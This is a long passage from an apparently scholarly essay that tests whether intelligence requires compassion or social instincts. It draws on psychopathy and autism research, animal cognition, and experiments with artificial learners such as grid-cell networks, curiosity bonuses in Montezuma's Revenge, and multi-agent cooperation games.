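Byrnes's argument also requires that such people lack compassion. Psychologists divide empathy into cognitive empathy, which is close to what we have called social understanding, and affective empathy, which means sharing or responding to another person's feelings. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 14 studies of people who were not patients, found a correlation of −.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy. Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because psychopathy questionnaires include questions about callousness.

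Social understanding suffers much less. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies in which 7,463 people had to work out what others thought or felt, for instance by judging an expression from a photograph of the eyes. Performance correlated with psychopathy at −.13, much weaker than the figures it cites for depression (.28) and schizophrenia (about .5).

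Findings about psychopathic traits and understanding others can depend on whether people rate themselves or take a test. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026), people with more psychopathic traits rated themselves as much worse at understanding others (−.55, after allowing for age and gender). But these traits were almost unrelated to how well people understood others on a test (−.04), though people with more of them still responded less to others' feelings on the same test (−.35). This is what we would expect of people who can read others but have little interest in doing so.

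In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen argues that people diagnosed with psychopathy do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control, and that courts should stop relying on the diagnosis. A meta-analysis, *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, gives him some support. Across eight studies, mostly of male offenders, total psychopathy scores had no relationship with how strongly people responded to emotional material (effect size −.01).

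If Larsen is right, we can learn little from the averages about intelligence without compassion, because many of the people in the samples had plenty of compassion. Byrnes could reply that he needs only a few clear cases, however a clinician would label them. That is true, but his argument would then depend heavily on whether his acquaintances lacked compassion or simply didn't act on it.

In a brain-scan experiment described in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, people watched clips of a hand being hurt and had their own hand hurt in the same way. When they just watched, adults with psychopathy showed less of the brain activity that comes with feeling pain oneself than other people did. When the experimenters told them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, the difference disappeared. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*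 makes the general point that people who don't normally respond to emotional material may still be able to.

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners for *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. Those with high psychopathy scores showed normal brain responses when they imagined a painful accident happening to themselves, but not when they imagined it happening to somebody else. This also casts some doubt on the idea that people model themselves and others with a single circuit and so come to care about both.

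Even if these people still have the capacity for empathy, that doesn't show that their intelligence depends on it. A man who feels empathy for an injured stranger only when a scientist asks him to can presumably do arithmetic without feeling it.

The social instincts that high-functioning sociopaths use all the time are harder to dismiss. Byrnes concedes that sociopaths of this kind have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. He thinks everybody has roughly the same circuits, but the strength of each drive varies between people and can be so low that the drive is effectively absent. So these people may show that a mind can do without much compassion, but they don't show that it can do without any interest in people or any wish to impress them.

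They also grew up among people with the usual instincts, who fed them, talked to them and sent them to school. They may have learned some of what they know about feelings from those people. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which a man who had taught empathy to psychopaths concludes that his class had become "a finishing school for them", where they learned to fake empathy more convincingly.

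### Patient S.M. and autism

Byrnes also mentions S.M., an American woman whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides of the brain by a rare genetic disease. Her intelligence is in the normal range, though towards the lower end. In 2011, Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that they took her to a pet shop full of snakes and spiders, walked her through a haunted house and showed her horror films, and saw no sign of fear. She also trusts strangers unusually readily and is comfortable standing much closer to them than most people are.

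S.M.'s case is good evidence that a person can reason, hold a conversation and raise children with very little fear or social wariness. It doesn't show whether a person could do these things without compassion, because people who know her describe her as friendly, and she can feel other emotions. Byrnes says that she more or less lacks negative social emotions, which may be an overstatement.

Her one difficulty with social understanding was that she couldn't recognise fear in photographs of faces. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found in 2005 that she wasn't looking at the eyes. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear as well as anybody, but she stopped looking once they stopped reminding her. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that a general intelligence may need some built-in push to attend to people, though it also suggests that an instruction can have the same effect.

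Autistic people often notice and enjoy different things in company than other people do. Some have an intellectual disability, but many have average or high intelligence, so social differences evidently don't rule out high ability. Byrnes guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

Autistic people can have trouble working out what others are thinking and still be compassionate. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared autistic boys with boys who had psychopathic tendencies. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking but cared less about hurting them. The autistic boys had more trouble working it out but cared as much as other boys did. The review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* describes a similar contrast in brain scans of 58 men. The 19 psychopathic offenders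 responded weakly to almost every emotional expression except crying, while the 20 autistic men responded weakly only to laughter and disgust.

Some of the trouble autistic people have in reading others may also come from differences between autistic and non-autistic people. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, points out that non-autistic people are bad at reading autistic people too. Autism therefore shows that general intelligence is compatible with more than one way of relating to people, but Byrnes needs a stronger claim about compassion.

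### Animals that live alone

Octopuses are more solitary than any human being. In most species, the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young have nobody to teach them. Adults mostly avoid one another except to mate. A common octopus lives only a year or two and does all its learning alone.

In 2016, Jonas Richter and colleagues gave seven common octopuses an L-shaped container with food inside. To get the container through a tight hole in a partition, the octopus had to pull it partway, then let go or push to turn it. Once an animal had mastered this, the researchers turned the container round, replaced the clear partition with an opaque one, or changed the container's position from one trial to the next. All seven octopuses solved every version. They slowed down at each change and then quickly recovered, so they had not simply memorised a sequence of movements. In the wild,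 some octopuses carry coconut shells across the seabed to hide in later.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. So octopuses developed their problem-solving separately from ours, and apparently without much help from social life. Some species live close together in places and signal to one another, but nobody has seen an octopus look after a sick neighbour. The example is limited because no octopus can do what an AGI would have to do. Perhaps social instincts become necessary for tasks much harder than opening a container, such as founding a company.

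### The social brain hypothesis

The opposite view is that primates, and especially humans, became clever because they lived in groups. An animal that lives in a group has to keep track of allies, rivals and relatives, and of how they get on with one another. The number of pairs grows much faster than the group, from 10 in a group of 5 to 1,225 in a group of 50.

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar gave this social brain hypothesis its best-known test in 1992. He compared 38 groups of related species (genera) of primates, using the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. His equation for the average group size N in terms of this ratio C is approximately

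N = 1.24 × C^3.39

Doubling the ratio multiplies the expected group size by about ten. The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives the famous prediction that people naturally live in groups of about 148. But this estimate is very uncertain. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2021 with newer methods, they got a plausible range of 2 to 520 for humans.

A correlation across species can also mislead because related species resemble each other. If an ancestor had a big brain and lived in big groups, its twenty descendant species would be much closer to one observation than to twenty. Modern studies use the primate family tree to correct for this.

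In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues used data on more than 140 species to test whether diet, group size, social system or mating system best predicted brain size for an animal of a given weight. Diet was the best predictor, and the social measures added little predictive power. Fruit eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf eaters of the same weight. Fruit is richer in energy than leaves, and an animal that eats it has to remember where the trees are, know when the fruit ripens and sometimes get the food out of a shell.

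Later studies have complicated the result:

- Lauren Powell and colleagues (2017) analysed two large sets of primate data. They found links between brain size and diet or range but little sign of an effect of group size. However, the results shifted with the data set, even when they used the same species.
- Dunbar and Susanne Shultz (2017) replied to this kind of finding that a better diet supplies the energy for a large brain but doesn't explain what the brain is for. They also consider the neocortex a better measure than the whole brain.
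- Mark Grabowski and colleagues (2023) used a method that estimates how a trait adapts over time, and found that both diet and social complexity mattered. In their analysis, a shift to eating leaves made brains smaller, and a more complex social life made them larger.

So social life probably contributed to large primate brains, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Brain size is also only a stand-in for intelligence, so it makes sense to test the animals directly.

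For a 2016 paper, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave 140 carnivores from 39 species at nine North American zoos half an hour each to unlatch a steel puzzle box, scaled to the animal's size and baited with a favourite food. Forty-nine animals (35%) succeeded. Species with larger brains relative to their body size did better, but species that live in larger groups did not. Bears, which are mostly solitary, opened the box about 70% of the time, whereas no meerkat or mongoose opened it.

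A smaller experiment by Natalia Borrego and Michael Gaines (2016) had the opposite result. Lions and spotted hyenas, which live in groups, beat leopards and tigers at getting meat out of a box. But the experiment compared only four species, so some other difference between them could easily explain the result. In a broader comparison, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 567 animals from 36 species two tests of self-control. In one, the animals had to reach around a transparent cylinder for food instead of bumping into it. Among the primates, species with more varied diets did better, but those with larger groups did not.

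These tests used puzzles about food and objects, so they can't rule out that group living sharpens social understanding. But they make it hard to argue that an animal must be sociable to be good at solving problems in general.

### Learning from other people

Humans may stand out more for their ability to learn other people's solutions than for their ability to solve problems. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving physical and social tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as choosing the right tool to reach a reward. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following a gaze or understanding a gesture.

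| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills that appear early and let children absorb their culture, which improves their other abilities. Critics object that the experimenters were human, so the apes had to understand and copy members of another species while the children did not. The experiment also tested only social understanding and imitation, not compassion.

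In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but they didn't prepare it properly. They filled their stomachs every day and still wasted away. Henrich thinks intelligent people usually fare this badly in an unfamiliar environment, because human groups survive on knowledge that built up over many generations and that nobody could work out alone.

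He argues that people can acquire this knowledge because they have instincts for it. Children pay special attention to successful and admired people, copy them in detail even when some steps look pointless, and care about following local norms. These are social instincts as we have defined them, so his argument is closer than the social brain hypothesis to the view that human intelligence needs social instincts to work. It resembles the proposal by Jilk and colleagues that an AGI needs social drives to develop.

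An AI, however, can learn culture from records. Burke and Wills could have followed a written recipe for nardoo without admiring its author. An AI trained to predict text is rewarded only for predicting what people wrote, so it learns from them without the admiration that makes a child pay attention. Language models have already absorbed a great deal of human knowledge this way.

But records are incomplete. Nobody had written the recipe down for the explorers, and people still teach each other many practical skills by demonstration. An AI might have to watch people at work, ask questions and persuade them to answer. That would take social understanding and perhaps good manners, but the AI could treat both as means to an end, as a journalist might with a source.

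In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2023), Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that learning algorithms now absorb data so well that the bottleneck is producing new data. They say that much of the novelty in nature comes from creatures interacting, through arms races, social learning and culture that accumulates. They note that AI has already gained from such interaction in games such as StarCraft II, where programs improved by playing against one another.

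If they are right, the best route to AGI may involve many agents. But an arms race produces novelty because the agents are trying to beat each other, so spiteful agents would produce it as well as kind ones. New data also don't have to come from other agents. An AGI working on a solar cell could build one and measure how much electricity it produced.

### What natural variation can't tell us

The only species with human-level intelligence is very social, so we can't determine by comparing species whether that intelligence required social instincts. Comparing people only partly solves this problem, because everyone inherits much the same brain. Octopuses are much more different from us, but they are also far less capable. To test whether social instincts are necessary, we would need an animal as solitary as an octopus and as intelligent as a human, but we know of none.

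Evidence that social life helped intelligence evolve also doesn't show that intelligence needs social instincts to work. War sped up the development of electronic computers, but computers don't need a war to run. Even if Dunbar were right about every primate, he would have explained why large brains benefited our ancestors, and an engineer can build an AGI for a different reason. Studies of individuals with unusual social instincts are more relevant to the engineer, because they concern how a mind works once it exists.

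Every capable person with little compassion has lived in a society that other people kept going, so those studies don't rule out the possibility that a society made up entirely of such people would never have developed science. This would matter for an AGI that had to start a civilisation from nothing. But an AGI that people built would, much like the sociopath, start with libraries, laboratories and schools that it didn't have to create.

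## Experiments with artificial learners: what appears without being built in

Programmers can choose an artificial learner's motives from scratch, which researchers can't do with an animal, and see what develops. If a trait appears that nobody tried to build, competence may require it. However, programmers often build in more than they realise. The network's design, the training data and the reward function can each favour a trait, so the most informative experiments change the set-up and check whether the trait still appears.

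### Is there one best way to learn?

Steven Byrnes suggests that there may be one best algorithm for figuring things out and getting things done, and that the brain may already use it. He compares general intelligence to the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The obvious way to calculate it takes about N² steps for N samples, while the fast Fourier transform takes about N × log₂ N. For a million samples, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a version of the fast method around 1805, and James Cooley and John Tukey found it again in 1965. Byrnes would expect aliens to use it too. He says the comparison with intelligence isn't a strong argument.

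Calculating a Fourier transform is an imperfect analogy for "figuring things out". Everyone who calculates a Fourier transform wants the same answer, but "figuring things out" has no exact definition, and the best method for a learner with little data may not be the best for one with a lot. Still, Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects AI researchers to end up with the same broad design as the brain, and in at least one case engineers and evolution seem to have arrived at the same method.

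This is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward is still to come. At each moment it calculates how wrong the estimate was:

prediction error = r + γ × V(next moment) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error raises the estimate and a negative one lowers it. The learner doesn't have to wait for the final result, because it can check each estimate against the next.

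Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this formula with recordings from monkeys that got fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, γ is 1:

| Event | Prediction error | What most of the dopamine neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before the monkey has learned to expect it | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Fired a burst |
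| Light comes on after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Fired a burst |
| Juice arrives after the light, as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Did not change |
| Juice fails to arrive after the light | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fired less than usual |

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that other researchers have found the same pattern across tasks, species and recording methods. Dopamine also seems to cause learning. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it normally learns nothing about a sound that accompanies the light, because the food is no surprise. But if researchers stimulate the rat's dopamine neurons when the food arrives, it learns about the sound too.

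This is not quite a case of independent discovery, because data on how animals learn inspired the algorithm. But Sutton and Barto didn't copy it from dopamine neurons, whose response came as a surprise, and programs also learned to play backgammon and chess very well using the method. It seems that prediction errors are a good way to learn about rewards, and that evolution and engineers both arrived at it.

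Mice seem to inherit the circuit. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes unpublished work in which Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard stimulated neurons that send signals to the dopamine neurons. Even in untrained mice, the dopamine neurons responded roughly as the formula predicts. So the algorithm did not emerge from learning in mice, and it doesn't in software either, where programmers write it.

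The match is also less exact than it first appeared. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), the response to the cue appeared after about 25 trials without a reward, but the dip for a missing reward took about 107. Under the standard formula, the two should develop together. Dudhabhate and Costa add that some dopamine neurons don't follow the formula, and that dopamine also helps animals learn when there is no reward. They think researchers may soon revise the theory heavily or abandon it.

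Not all capable learners use this method. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its language model R1-Zero to solve maths problems. The training compared the scores of several answers to the same problem and kept no running estimate of future reward.

Whatever the formula's exact role in the brain, it works for any reward r. A monkey's dopamine neurons respond to juice. According to Asterisk, a young songbird's respond when it sings a note closer to its tutor's song than expected. A programmer can set r to reward winning at backgammon. Two agents could therefore learn by the same rule and have no goals in common.

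### Grid cells in artificial networks

Grid cells looked like a better example of something that emerges by itself. Neuroscientists discovered them in rats in 2005. Each one fires at many places in a room, which together form a regular triangular pattern. Grid cells help an animal use its own movements to keep track of where it is, which is called path integration. Place cells, in a nearby part of the brain, typically fire in only one or a few places.

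Grid cells come in groups, called modules, with different spacings, which lets a few cells distinguish many positions. Suppose an animal lives on a path with 12 positions. With one place cell for each position, it needs 12 cells. Seven are enough if they form two modules, one of three cells and one of four, and the cells in each module take turns being active as the animal walks. Each position then has its own combination of active cells, because the pattern doesn't repeat for 3 × 4 = 12 steps. The animal's position is also easy to update, since each step forward moves the activity on by one cell in both modules, wherever the animal is.

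In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained artificial networks to work out their position from their movements, as did Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei in a separate study. Both groups reported that the networks developed grid-like units, which the researchers had not built in. This suggested that any good navigator would develop such units.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated room 2.2 metres across, to test whether the networks would develop grid cells. Most learned to work out their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed even one unit that might count as a grid cell.

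Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the output the programmers trained the network to produce. No grids appeared when a network had to report its coordinates, or when it had to activate output units that each responded most strongly near one spot and less strongly further away. They appeared when each output unit was active near its spot and suppressed in a ring around it. A target of this shape emphasises one distance, and its width set the spacing of the grid. This target did not make the networks better at navigating, and real place cells don't have the ring. The researchers had therefore built much of the grid into the target without describing it that way.

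Sorscher, Mel and colleagues soon defended their position in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), arguing that grids appear exactly when their theory predicts. The theory, set out in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, uses the mathematics of pattern formation to explain why networks whose units can't have negative activity should favour triangular grids over square ones.

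Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, reply that this theory is about the targets, not navigation. The same targets can produce grids in networks that receive no information about movement. Grids also often fail to appear where the theory predicts them. In one search of 1,086 networks, only one produced better grids than the researchers' preferred target usually did. Two copies of that network, which differed only in their random starting settings, produced poor grids.

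Both sides thus accept that grids depend on the set-up, which is enough to reject the claim that learning to navigate produces them by itself. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and give a more useful answer. They calculated the best way to represent position under different conditions. If there are more neurons than positions to tell apart, simple place cells are always best. If neurons are scarce, the best code depends on two other things:

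| | No need to track movement | Must track movement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scoring, which keeps rewarding the separation of positions that are already distinct | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Scoring that concentrates on positions that are easily confused | Cells that each fire in several scattered places | Several modules of grid cells, as in animals |

Grid cells therefore seem to be a requirement that comes from limited resources. An agent has good reason to use them if it must track its movements with few neurons, but not if it has plenty. Dorrell and Whittington developed some of the theory they favour, though they draw on models from several groups.

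A unit that looks like a grid cell may do a different job from a real one. In mice, disrupting the grid cells impairs path integration, which is tracking position from one's own movement. In some artificial networks, units with striped patterns do this tracking, and the network can navigate without its grid units. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like units even in networks that learned tasks unrelated to space, and took this as a sign that grids are a generally effective code. But it could equally mean that vaguely grid-like patterns arise easily. Critics of the 2018 DeepMind result found that its units were about as grid-like as smoothed random noise.

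### Do different networks come to represent the world alike?

The case for convergence may be stronger for whole networks than for single units. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues argued that as AI models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They suggested that this happens because both kinds of data come from the same world, and because fewer ways of representing it work when a model has to do more tasks.

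Huh and colleagues gave about 1,000 pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten others that each model treated as most similar. The score for that item was the fraction of the ten that appeared on both models' lists. Language models that were better at language agreed more with the vision models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance and far below 1, which would be full agreement. The researchers said they didn't know whether to call this weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

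Later tests have had mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) taught a program to translate between the internal codes of different text models without showing it any matching pairs, which would be impossible if the codes had no common structure. But all these models had learned from human text, so the common structure could come from that text.

In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that making a network bigger can by itself raise some similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. Different models still had the same things as close neighbours, but the distances between those things differed. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture, some found by people choosing among random variations and others by ordinary training. The pictures were almost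 identical, but the networks were organised very differently inside. Good performance on a single narrow task evidently doesn't determine the representation, although Huh and colleagues expected convergence mainly in models that do many tasks.

Cheung has since argued, in *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026), that we should not expect AI to keep getting more like the brain. He accepts that similarity to the brain is a useful sign of competence up to roughly human level, but thinks that better systems may need representations unlike ours. His main example is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had estimated that a human would play it only once in 10,000 times. The example is suggestive, but an unusual move could also come from looking further ahead with a fairly human-like representation of the board.

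The theorems about world models are compatible with either view, because an agent could store the information in any format.

Some researchers look for similarities in how human and artificial minds are organised. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. It holds that the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared space whose contents are available to all of them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. This might be a sign that capable minds need some way to share information widely. But standard language models have a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to, so their designers already built in part of what a workspace needs. The models also learned from text by people, who presumably have such a workspace. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to look for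 the structure in models with a different design, or in capable models that learned from something other than human writing.

### When does a learner need curiosity?

Byrnes lists curiosity among the drives that general intelligence may need, at least early in training. Experiments with the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* show why. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and climb up again to reach a key before scoring any points. A DeepMind program that matched or beat people at many Atari games in 2015 scored zero on this game. It began with random moves, which almost never lead to the key, so it had no reward to learn from.

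One solution is to add an exploration bonus to the reward. In a simple version,

bonus = β / √N

where N is how often the program has seen a situation and β sets the strength of the bonus. The first visit earns β, the hundredth earns a tenth of that, and the ten-thousandth earns a hundredth. Nearly every screen in a video game is slightly different, so Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2016) had a model estimate how familiar each one was. With the bonus, their program explored 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. Without it, the program explored two.

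In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained a program to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge and gave it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. They measured how unfamiliar a screen was by how badly a second network made predictions about it. The program averaged about 8,000 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player.

Curiosity can also distract a program from its task. Burda and colleagues tested another bonus, which rewarded programs for failing to predict what they would see next. The test took place in a maze with a television that showed random pictures. Because the pictures were unpredictable, the programs kept earning the bonus by watching them, and took much longer to find the way out. This supports Byrnes's suggestion that curiosity needs direction, though it doesn't show that curiosity has to be directed towards people.

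Programs can also score well without a bonus for novelty. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) wrote one that keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It averaged over 43,000 points, but its search procedure favours unfamiliar places, so the programmers had still built in a substitute for the bonus. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen (2018) got 74,500 points by using a single demonstration in which a person had already done the exploring. Their program practised from the end of the demonstration and gradually started earlier.

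The evidence suggests that a curiosity drive matters mostly when rewards are hard to find. Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues (2020) tested several exploration bonuses across many Atari games and found that they helped in *Montezuma's Revenge* but were generally no better than occasional random moves elsewhere. Eric Chen and colleagues (2022) had the bonus adjust automatically to how much the program needed to explore, which worked better than leaving it at full strength. Curiosity can therefore help a learner at some times and hinder it at others. This fits Byrnes's view that programmers could eventually turn the drive off. However, an AGI that kept meeting new problems might need it again, unless it had learned when exploring is useful.

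Learners that start from human writing seem to have less need of a curiosity bonus. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and the right format, and its score on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It didn't need the bonus because it could already solve some of the problems. If a model has a 15% chance of solving a problem, it has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and it can then learn from the success. A program making random moves in *Montezuma's Revenge* is far less likely to have a success to learn from.

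Runpeng Dai and colleagues (2025) still improved results on similar problems by about three percentage points when they added a curiosity bonus, so curiosity can help a language model even if it isn't necessary. A learner that starts from nothing can also do without curiosity if programmers reward enough of the intermediate steps. Danijar Hafner and colleagues built a program that learned to find diamonds in the game *Minecraft* with no human examples and no curiosity bonus, but they rewarded it for each of twelve steps, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe.

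### Selfish learners in groups

Curiosity is useful even to a learner that is alone. Researchers test whether learners also develop concern for one another by putting them in games where each can gain at the expense of the others.

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind let pairs of self-interested programs learn two such games by trial and error. In Gathering, each player gets 1 point for every apple it collects. It can also fire a beam at the other player, and two hits remove that player from the game for a while. Firing earns no points directly. The programs mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but when apples were scarce, they learned to fire often so that they could collect without competition.

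In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, each wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The higher the reward for a joint catch compared with a lone one, the more the wolves learned to hunt together.

The programs learned both aggression and friendliness from the games' rewards, without anyone building either in. Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the networks, which affects how complicated a strategy a program can learn. Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. If cooperation came with ability, larger networks should have cooperated more in both games. These networks were very small by today's standards, but the result is what we would expect if greater ability makes an agent better at getting whatever its reward function rewards.

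### Adding guilt and envy

Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) used two harder games with five players each. In Cleanup, apples are worth 1 point each but grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks everything is left with nothing. Selfish learners did badly in both games, because each earned more in the short run by leaving others to clean the river or hold back from picking.

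Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward function to include a dislike of inequality, using a formula from economics:

felt reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Both terms are averages over all the other players. The α term, which we can call envy, counts anyone who isn't ahead as zero, and the β term, which we can call guilt, counts anyone who isn't behind as zero. The experiments compared players' recent rewards.

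Guilt helped a great deal in Cleanup. It slightly lowered a player's reward as soon as the player went on eating while others cleaned, so the player could learn from the penalty before the river filled up. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but envy helped much more, even when only one of the five players had it. Envy worked because players could fine each other. A fine took 1 point from the player who imposed it and 50 from the player who received it.

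Suppose four players have 6 points each and a greedy fifth player has 14. One of the four is envious, so its felt reward is its own points minus α times the average amount by which the other players are ahead. The greedy player is 8 ahead and the other three are level, an average of 2, so with α = 5 the felt reward is 6 − 5 × 2 = −4. If the envious player gives up 1 point to fine the greedy one 50, it has 5 points and the greedy player has −36. The other three are now 1 point ahead, an average of 0.75, so its felt reward rises to 5 − 5 × 0.75 = 1.25. A selfish player would only drop from 6 points to 5, so it would have no immediate reason to fine anyone. Once somebody was handing out fines, the others learned to pick fewer apples.

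These experiments show that adding a social motive can make a group do better, even if the motive is unkind. Envy protected the apples in Harvest, though few designers would want an AGI to have it. Hughes and colleagues wrote both motives into the reward function, so neither shows that such motives come with intelligence.

### Can altruism evolve in a program?

Jane Wang and colleagues (2019) used an evolutionary process to select the motives instead. Each program in a population of 50 had a small extra network that calculated an additional reward for the program from the rewards of everyone in its group. During its life, the program learned to play Cleanup or Harvest in groups of five. Between lives, the evolutionary process copied the more successful extra networks with small changes and removed the less successful ones.

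When Wang and colleagues put the programs into random groups and selected them by their own scores, altruism did not become established. To see why, suppose that in a simple version of Cleanup, cleaning takes 2 points from the cleaner and gives 1 point to each of the five players, including the cleaner. The cleaner loses 1 point overall and the others gain 1 each. Free riders therefore always do better than the cleaners in their own group, even though five cleaners would get 3 points each and five free riders would get none.

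Cooperation evolved when the researchers grouped cooperative programs together, so that they mostly helped each other. It also evolved in random groups if all five players shared the same extra network and selection depended on how the whole group did. In both arrangements, helpful motives spread because of the help they cause, much as they do among related animals.

The researchers in this experiment supplied an input for other players' rewards and a form of selection that favoured helping, but they did not write the altruistic motive itself. When they changed the selection, altruism did not appear, although the programs had the same ability to learn. This is perhaps the closest experimental parallel to the view that human compassion came from the particular conditions in which our ancestors evolved. It also suggests that designers could produce social motives without first working out how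 the human ones operate, if they can find the right conditions and check the result.

### Cooperation by adapting to the other player

More recent work gets cooperation from selfish learners without adding any social motive. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, the pay-offs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
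|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | You get 0, they get 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, they get 0 | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, you get more in that round by defecting, so simple learners that treat the other player as part of the environment usually both defect and get 1 each. They may do better over many rounds if each considers that its choices change what the other learns. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues found that this could lead to cooperation, but in such work one player typically had to know something about how the other learned.

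In 2026, Marissa Weis and colleagues, including Meulemans, largely removed this requirement. They trained networks that could remember the whole game so far against a mixture of opponents, some with simple fixed strategies and some that were learning too. The networks came to cooperate in stages:

1. A network didn't know which opponent it had drawn, so it learned to work this out from the first few rounds and adapt.
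2. Because it adapted, an opponent could push it around, for instance by cooperating just often enough to make giving in worthwhile while keeping the larger share.
3. When two such networks met, each tried to push the other towards cooperating, and they settled into cooperation.

The networks learned to defect if they trained only against other learners or were told which opponent they faced. Cooperation therefore depended on two conditions the researchers had built in, a mixture of opponents and no information about which one a network was facing.

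As with the AGI and its trading partner, self-interest leads to cooperation here only because each player can respond to the other. The best strategy in the table against a player who always cooperates is to defect every time and collect 5 instead of 3.

### Where learning converges and wanting does not

The guilt and envy experiments most clearly separate how a learner learns from what it wants. The selfish, guilty and envious players used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm in the same games, but behaved differently because their reward functions differed. The dopamine recordings and the comparisons of language and vision models give some evidence that very different learners can end up with similar methods or knowledge, though the similarity is partial and often depends on the set-up. No comparable evidence has turned up that different learners come to want similar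 things. Where their behaviour did converge, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the incentives explain it without assuming any concern for the other player.

Few of these experiments looked for concern for others, so they don't show that it never emerges from learning. A researcher can tell whether two programs cooperate by counting apples. To find out whether one cares about the other, the researcher would have to give it a chance to help a player who couldn't repay it, in a game where helping had never been rewarded. Leibo's and Weis's programs also learned in very simple worlds. A program that sees another player as a few coloured squares has little opportunity to develop a rich idea of pain that applies to itself and others.

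Beren Millidge argues that empathy begins when a learned reward model confuses other people's experiences with the agent's own. Researchers could test this fairly directly by training a selfish agent with a detailed world model, measuring how it responds when it first sees another agent get hurt, and checking whether the response fades with experience, as Byrnes predicts. If the response persisted in more capable agents with nothing added to protect it, that would greatly strengthen the case that competence favours compassion.

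The largest gap in the evidence concerns systems that can do what people do, which are the ones the argument is about. No one has trained such a system without a great deal of human-made data. Today's most capable systems learn first from human writing, so when they behave like people towards others, the behaviour could come from their intelligence or from that writing.

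## Evidence from language models: social behaviour learned from human text

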